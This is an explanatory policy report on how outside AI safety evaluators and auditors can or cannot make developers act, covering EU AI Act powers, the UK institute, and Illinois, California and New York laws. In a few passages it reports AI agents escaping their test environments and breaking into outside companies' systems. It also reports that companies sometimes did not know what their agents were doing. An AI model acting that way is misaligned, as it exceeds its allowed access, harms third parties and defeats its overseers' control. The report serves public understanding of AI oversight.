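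Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that standards for such work don't exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes a more basic gap, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI has not given anyone the access Altman promised, though the assessments are worth having.

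According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner's agency can issue formal orders. METR can publish its criticism and publicly object to redactions, but the terms Anthropic announced cover only access and publication and do not address fixing the problems evaluators find.

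### Why developers act on advice anyway

When AI developers follow advice from evaluators who cannot compel them, they do so partly because good advice helps them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots and public trust among the purposes of outside assessment. Many people at these companies also worry about the same dangers as the evaluators.

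Reputation matters more to AI developers when trust in them is low. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI announced its four evaluators the same week California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and that it linked the evaluators to its commitments under the accord. Anthropic invited METR to study its data while preparing to go public.

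Developers also expect regulation. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law, and a panel advising California's governor has proposed compulsory audits. A company that already works with evaluators can influence what such laws require, or argue that they are unnecessary. This reason to cooperate would weaken if regulation came to seem unlikely.

Outside advice can also gain force through a body inside the company that has power over releases. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it met no pushback. An evaluator who can report directly to such a committee doesn't depend on the team whose model is being evaluated. The committee still answers to OpenAI, and the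 public knows little about when or why it used this power.

### Why evaluators may hold back

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, so the pressure isn't mainly about fees. But developers give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted, and without access METR would have much less to evaluate.

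METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledged that the need for strong relationships had shaped a pilot assessment of several companies. The assessment included a "silent exit" option. If a company can leave without disclosure, readers can't tell whether the remaining companies are typical.

Approval rights over publication create a similar problem. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review that criticised its survey, but it did not veto or redact any of it. METR said that OpenAI's review of its gpt-oss account left the conclusions unchanged, but OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft and published papers. That comparison would have helped readers see how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria.

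None of this proves that METR softened its conclusions. It published severe criticism of Anthropic's evidence while Anthropic had a veto. But any softening would be hard to detect, because it could happen when an evaluator decides which question to ask or whether to call a problem "significant" or "minor".

Employees may hold back too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The firings give their former colleagues a reason to say less, whichever account is correct.

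California's panel suggested that state officials might assign evaluators to developers, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. An assigned evaluator would have less need to please the company but would still need a legal right of access. AI evaluators still mostly depend on developers to invite them, without a court order like the one that backed Gujarat's auditors.

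## What European law lets regulators do with an AI evaluation

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, can give an outside assessment legal force through supervision or certification. The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It can base a demand on a finding about one of the most capable models, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. Notified bodies certify certain "high-risk" AI systems before sale, though most developers of such systems may assess their own. The evaluators in the previous section test general-purpose models, so the Commission's powers matter far more to them than certification does.

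### Testing duties and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on it. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

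Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model on sale in Europe gives usable help in one attempt out of twenty when asked how to make a nerve agent, despite a filter meant to prevent this. The evaluator recommends a better filter, and the developer refuses to build one. Article 55 doesn't oblige the developer to follow the advice, but it does require the developer to reduce systemic risks, so the finding could help the Commission prove a breach.

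ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Her description goes further than Article 55, which requires testing but doesn't say that an outsider must do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance, contains a clearer commitment to outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

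Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer may skip this outside testing if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through a full assessment. A developer may also skip it after searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finding nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

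The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, but the developer itself compares the models. The other exception reflects a real shortage of evaluators, though a developer may also attract few candidates because it offers poor access or a rushed timetable. The AI Office can question the developer's reasons afterwards.

### Alerts and requests for information

The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send a "qualified alert". According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), this takes a simple majority of the members, which would be 31 of the 60. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. It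 doesn't have to act or give the panel a reasoned reply by any deadline.

In the nerve-agent case, the developer's first enforceable duty to the Commission would probably be to answer its questions. *Article 91* lets the Commission request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission could therefore ask for the evaluator's full report, including passages the developer had removed before publication. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, provided the panel gives adequate reasons.

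The developer must supply the information, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so or for giving a misleading answer. But at this stage the developer only has to disclose what it knows about the filter, not improve it.

### The Commission's own evaluation

If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint independent experts for this work and request access to the model, including its source code.

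The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specify that the European Commission can request access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. By comparison, METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic excludes the model's architecture, and OpenAI and Apollo agreed on the questions in advance.

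The developer can object to an expert who it believes lacks independence or competence, but the Commission makes the choice. In judging independence, the Commission must take into account any contract the expert has had with any developer during at least the previous 12 months, though it doesn't have to exclude experts who had one. A strict reading would still cause difficulties, because METR and Apollo gained much of their experience through agreements with the companies they would be evaluating.

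### When a recommendation becomes a demand

A recommendation about the filter becomes enforceable when the Commission adopts it in a request under Article 93. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with the request.

| Step in the nerve-agent case | What the developer must do | Fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator recommends a better filter | Nothing about the recommendation itself | None |
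| The scientific panel sends an alert | Nothing; the alert goes to the AI Office | None |
| The Commission requests information | Answer fully and accurately | Yes |
| The Commission requests access for an evaluation | Let its testers use the model | Yes |
| The Commission requests a better filter under Article 93 | Build the filter | Yes |

The Commission could also fine the developer for breaching Article 55 without first requesting a particular fix, because the duty to reduce systemic risks doesn't depend on such a request. But it would have to prove the breach, and a fine alone wouldn't specify which changes the developer should make.

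Read literally, *Article 93* sets a stricter condition for asking a developer to improve a filter than for removing its model from the market. The European Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and an outside evaluator's report can't replace that evaluation. The article also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", without expressly requiring an evaluation. A developer facing a recall would surely argue in court that the Commission should have tested the model or tried a milder measure first.

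The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must have urgent grounds, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and preliminary evidence of an infringement. A developer might challenge this power, because Article 101 requires the Commission to set procedural arrangements, and a temporary ban is arguably more than that.

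The developer can also propose its own fix. In a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, it might offer to retrain the filter within six weeks and have an outside evaluator repeat the test. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer then has a remedy it knows it can carry out, and the outside test could become compulsory even though the original recommendation was optional.

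The consequence of breaking such a commitment is not entirely clear. If the Commission has closed its proceedings, it can reopen them. But the grounds for a fine in Article 101 don't include broken commitments, whereas the Digital Services Act's grounds for fining platforms do. The Commission might therefore have to prove the original infringement, or argue that a commitment counts as a measure it requested. A drafter copying this arrangement should list a broken commitment as a separate offence.

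### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps a developer's fine at 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

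The two limits are equal at €500 million of turnover. Below that, the fixed sum applies, which is 15% of turnover for the smallest company in the table. Above it, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. A large developer might lose more from a month's delay to an important model than from the largest possible fine, so the power to restrict sales is probably the stronger threat.

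The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent conduct. It must first share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. A developer that refuses to fix the filter could therefore still be fined long after it has replaced the model.

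### Which high-risk systems need a notified body

The Act's certification rules cover "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use. Some are put to sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit and identifying people from their faces. The others are regulated products that already need outside assessment, or safety components of those products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
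|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit or public benefits | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometric systems where those standards don't exist or the developer hasn't fully applied them | Normally a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that already assesses the product |

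A company that makes software to rank job applicants checks its own documents and quality system, signs a declaration and starts selling. This process produces no outside findings. A national authority can still investigate later and order a correction, but by then employers may have used the software on thousands of people.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI Act, and this delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the rules.

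The amending law of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until those dates, a developer doesn't need an AI Act certificate, so it can't lose one over a bad finding. An insulin pump that uses AI still needs its ordinary medical device certificate.

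If the standards are still not ready in December 2027, self-assessing companies will have to interpret broad legal requirements, while makers of face recognition will need a notified body to assess their systems. Once the standards are ready, those makers can follow them and avoid outside assessment. Better standards could therefore improve the systems while reducing how many of them get an outside assessment.

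This route also does little about the dangers that frontier evaluators look for. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system merely because it can help with a cyberattack, so its developer doesn't need a certificate before releasing it.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, which represents developers in dealings with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm article, gives the date as 29 August.

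One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a recipient. Mondaq's article explains that a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about some AI systems, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to respond.

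The Commission took a harder tone in September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*.

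In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. In the first four months of its powers, the Commission announced no evaluation of its own, no Article 93 request and no fine. Nobody has therefore yet seen an AI evaluation go through the whole process, though that pace isn't slow for a new supervisor.

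A formal case could depend on whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

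Under the official's answer, the Commission would have to wait for the escape before judging the precautions, which is awkward for a law meant to prevent harm. Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which helps the Commission's case. But the Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the courts may have to reconcile the two provisions. The outcome matters a great deal to evaluators, because their advice is usually easiest to follow before release.

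### Whether the Commission can check what developers tell it

Critics mostly accept that the Commission has enough legal power but doubt that it can verify the facts. In an open letter to EU leaders, three advocacy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

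Virkkunen's own account supports part of this criticism. Developers must report serious incidents, and she said they had sent reports. But she said that the Commission lacked an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission's power to punish a developer for hiding an incident doesn't help it discover incidents the developer has missed.

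Virkkunen still maintains that the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission can draw on the scientific panel and on its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that it has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. It is building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

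These are useful preparations, but 60 advisers cannot replace a permanent team that can run a difficult evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop shows that the AI Office was still asking outside experts how evaluators should work inside developers' companies. The critics are probably right that verification is the weaker part of the system. The Commission could best answer them by completing an evaluation, even of a model that turned out to be safe, because that would show developers that it can check their claims.

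Politics may also slow the Commission down. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the Commission's most likely first cases involve two of them. The Act sets no deadline for deciding how to respond to a serious finding, so the Commission can postpone a decision without explaining why.

### The British institute's lack of legal power

The UK has almost the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for years, and its reports led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards against biological misuse. But the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand access to a model, order a developer to fix it or impose a fine. If the developer in the nerve-agent case refused it access, the institute could only try to persuade the company or ask ministers to do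 so.

The Labour government took office in 2024 promising binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models. Parliament has not yet passed such a law, so the institute still works through voluntary agreements.

Like an accident investigator, the institute may get more candour from companies because it can't punish them. But its access is least secure when its findings are unwelcome. A modest British law could guarantee that access and leave decisions about repairs to a separate regulator, which would keep testing partly separate from punishment.

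## What American law requires after an AI audit

No American law yet makes a developer carry out what an AI safety auditor recommends. Illinois comes closest. Starting in 2028, the state will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the results, and it can fine them for some of the failings an auditor might report. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't make frontier developers hire one. New York State dropped an audit clause from its own law, and Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

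### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The threshold for operations is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

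From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. From that date, it must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty and the rules on publishing risk assessments. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could arrive well into 2028 or later.

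The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or taking notes. These limits make sense for the details of an unreleased model, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding.

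The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor describes and explains them and recommends how the developer can improve its compliance processes. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority, and sets out its own methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

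Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

These officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep its redactions even then. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act gives officials no express right to see the redacted material, even if they suspect it shows a serious deviation. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the state's Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's text.

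The Act protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation, so a hidden finding could still reach the state. It offers no similar protection to the auditor's staff, whom the developer can bind to confidentiality. By contrast, a listed company's financial auditor must sometimes report illegal acts directly to the SEC.

### What happens if the developer ignores the auditor

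Section 25 lists the violations that can lead to a penalty. A developer can be liable if it:

- fails to publish or send a document that meets the Act's requirements;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework;
- fails to have the audit done;
- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Illinois law does not list ignoring an auditor's recommendation as a violation, and it does not require the developer to reply. On this point it requires less than the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform must justify each recommendation it declines to follow.

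The last item on the list still gives the audit some force. In the previous section, a model helped with a nerve agent in one attempt out of twenty. Suppose its developer's framework promises to test the filter before every release, and the auditor finds that the company skipped the test twice. The auditor recommends that the company release no model until a named executive has signed the test results. The company can reject that recommendation without penalty, but it has already broken its framework, and the Attorney General now has a signed report describing how. If the company keeps claiming to follow the framework, it also risks a penalty for a false statement, and will find it harder to argue that it made the claim in good faith.

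Suppose instead that the company ran the test, saw the one-in-twenty result, and released the model anyway because its framework sets no limit. The auditor may then have no deviation to report, and the Act requires recommendations only on how to comply, so the company could pass the audit despite this more dangerous failing.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) similarly notes that several developers publish commitments too vague to violate, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer can also weaken a commitment if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

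A framework can also make the auditor's advice binding. If a developer promised in its framework to carry out every audit recommendation within 90 days or publish its reasons for refusing, breaking that promise would be a violation. The Act doesn't require such a clause, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it. But customers or investors could ask for one, and a company that already follows good advice would have to change very little to comply.

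### A million dollars beside half a billion

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue and $3 million is about 0.6%. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in roughly half an hour.

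The EU AI Act's cap on fines rises with turnover, so a developer with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court treated ten skipped tests as ten violations, one first and nine subsequent, the maximum penalty would be $28 million. A developer would surely argue that one faulty process is one violation.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The Act doesn't empower the Attorney General or the emergency agency to order a repair or keep a model off the market because of an audit finding, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact. A separate requirement in the Act works somewhat like a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which records details such as its owners, addresses and contacts.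 The legislature could have required the company to resolve its most serious audit findings before renewing that statement. Even then, the threat would be weak, because the penalty for operating without the statement is $1,000 a day.

A developer may worry more about publication than about the penalty. A signed statement that a company has not substantially complied with its own safety promises would be awkward to explain to a large customer, or to investors before a share sale.

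### Whether Illinois acted too early

The technology industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, arguing that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards to audit against. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

The NYU center calls the opponents' argument weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and a legal duty will create demand for auditors. It also thinks the limited scope is sensible while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Checking whether a company ran a test is much easier than deciding whether the test was good enough.

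That defence is mostly right, but evaluators such as METR and Apollo have given their most useful advice about the quality of tests and the behaviour of models, and the Illinois audit does not require advice on either. The center itself wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. In the meantime, it suggests that Illinois's emergency agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

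### New York City's experience with hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit but does not require anyone to act on the results. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool.

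The central measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 400 men and 120 of 400 women to the next round. The selection rates are 50% and 30%. Dividing the women's rate by the highest rate gives an impact ratio of 0.6. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

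Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate could cite the figure in a discrimination claim under other laws. Employers face fines for a missing audit, summary or notice, but not for a bad result. The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

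*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that soon after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The paper explains that the other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score decides the matter alone, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached on other grounds. Each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies, and nobody outside can see how it decided. An employer with an embarrassing ratio therefore has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

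Lara Groves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Work* (2024) after interviewing 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. The law had left key terms unclear, including what makes an auditor independent, so employers, software vendors and auditors had settled much of its meaning among themselves.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited this enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints in two years. Employers may have been complying, but rejected applicants seldom know that an algorithm was involved. Three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place.

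The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might have had an innocent explanation, but differences of judgment are unlikely to account for such a wide gap.

The Illinois Act avoids some of these problems. Few companies meet its thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the Attorney General can check both. The state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see which of them have no audit report on their websites. But the Act shares the more serious weakness that enforcement depends on an official reading the reports and deciding to sue, and it doesn't require the Attorney General to do either.

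### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for the people who carry out AI audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes them as two tiers, one compulsory and one voluntary.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" in the state. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work.

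California's AB 1405 requires an auditor to give the company it audited a report covering the audit's scope, its results and supporting documents, and remediation measures for the problems the auditor identified. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. AB 1405 does not require the company to carry out the remediation measures.

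The legislature also weakened one safeguard. According to the versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company soon after signing a favourable report.

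SB 813 creates the voluntary tier. The agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can suspend or end the designation for conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to include what it found at any company.

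California's SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit before developing or operating an AI system, according to the chaptered text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But SB 1119, another California law signed a day later, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

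### When the registry has to open

Early drafts of AB 1405 set a date of January 2027 for the registry, but the Act as passed sets 1 January 2029. Governor Newsom then brought the work forward in *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026. The order sets two easily confused deadlines.

| Task | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and application process for IVOs (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
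| Set up the registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The registry therefore opens on 1 December 2027. A governor can tell an agency to work faster but can't move up the date the legislature set for a prohibition, so auditors will be free to ignore California's registry for its first 13 months. It should still be useful to Illinois, where the first developers will be looking for auditors a month after it opens.

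### What an audit is worth in a lawsuit

Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit as evidence that it took care, but the court can still find that the developer didn't take enough care.

An early version of the bill went much further, giving developers certified by a private body a defence against some personal injury claims. This would have given the certifier power over them, because a developer that ignored the certifier's findings could have lost both the certificate and the legal protection. But developers would also have chosen and paid their certifier, and a lenient one would have left people harmed by the system with less chance of compensation. Given that TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud at the breast-implant maker PIP, the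 legislature was probably right to drop the idea until it had decided who appoints the certifier.

The remaining clause can also work against a developer. If an IVO tells a company that its filter fails one time in twenty and proposes a repair, the company does nothing, and someone later uses the model to make a poison, that report would be among the documents the victims' lawyers most wanted. The company could then face liability for ignoring the recommendation, even though no statute directly penalizes doing so.

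The threat of a lawsuit influences developers more when they think one is likely, and a catastrophe might leave a developer with too few assets to pay the victims anyway. The threat also gives a company worried about being sued a reason not to order an audit, since California doesn't require one and the report could be used against the company in court.

An IVO's finding could also support a case under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, which has been in force since January 2026. Like Illinois's law, it penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

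### California's proposals of November 2026

In his order, Newsom also asked a panel of four experts to advise on stronger laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order came after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, and that it revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That bill would have required yearly audits from January 2026 and let the Attorney General seek an injunction.

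The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that California, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent organisations test and verify compliance throughout a model's training, development and use. State standards would close the largest gap in the Illinois law. If the state set a standard for filters against chemical weapons, an auditor could report the one-in-twenty result as a finding regardless of what the developer's framework said.

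The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Gujarat experiment with factory auditors gives some support to assigning auditors this way.

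Another of the panel's recommendations would discourage thorough audits. The panel proposes funding CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. A developer would therefore pay more tax for a longer, more thorough audit than for a quick one. A charge based on revenue or computing power would raise the money without this effect.

The proposal that drew the most attention is an emergency shutdown power. State officials could order a developer to switch off a dangerous system if the company refuses to contain it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to show beforehand that they could shut a model down. The panel also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

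A shutdown order would be fully binding, but it suits only emergencies. Most audit findings resemble a skipped filter test, and no official would shut down a product used by millions of people over that. The FAA solved the same problem with Boeing by limiting its production. California's legislators would need a similar measure for AI, such as an order to repair a fault by a set date or a ban on releasing the next model until an auditor has confirmed the repair.

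All of this needs legislation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The public seems likely to support such bills, since about three quarters of Californians in a Carnegie Endowment survey that spring wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. But answers to such a general question are weak evidence of whether people would accept a particular bill's drawbacks, and the industry has already defeated or weakened several bills.

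### The clause New York removed

New York's RAISE Act was weakened in this way. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. According to the NYU center, the state first passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but the clause was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

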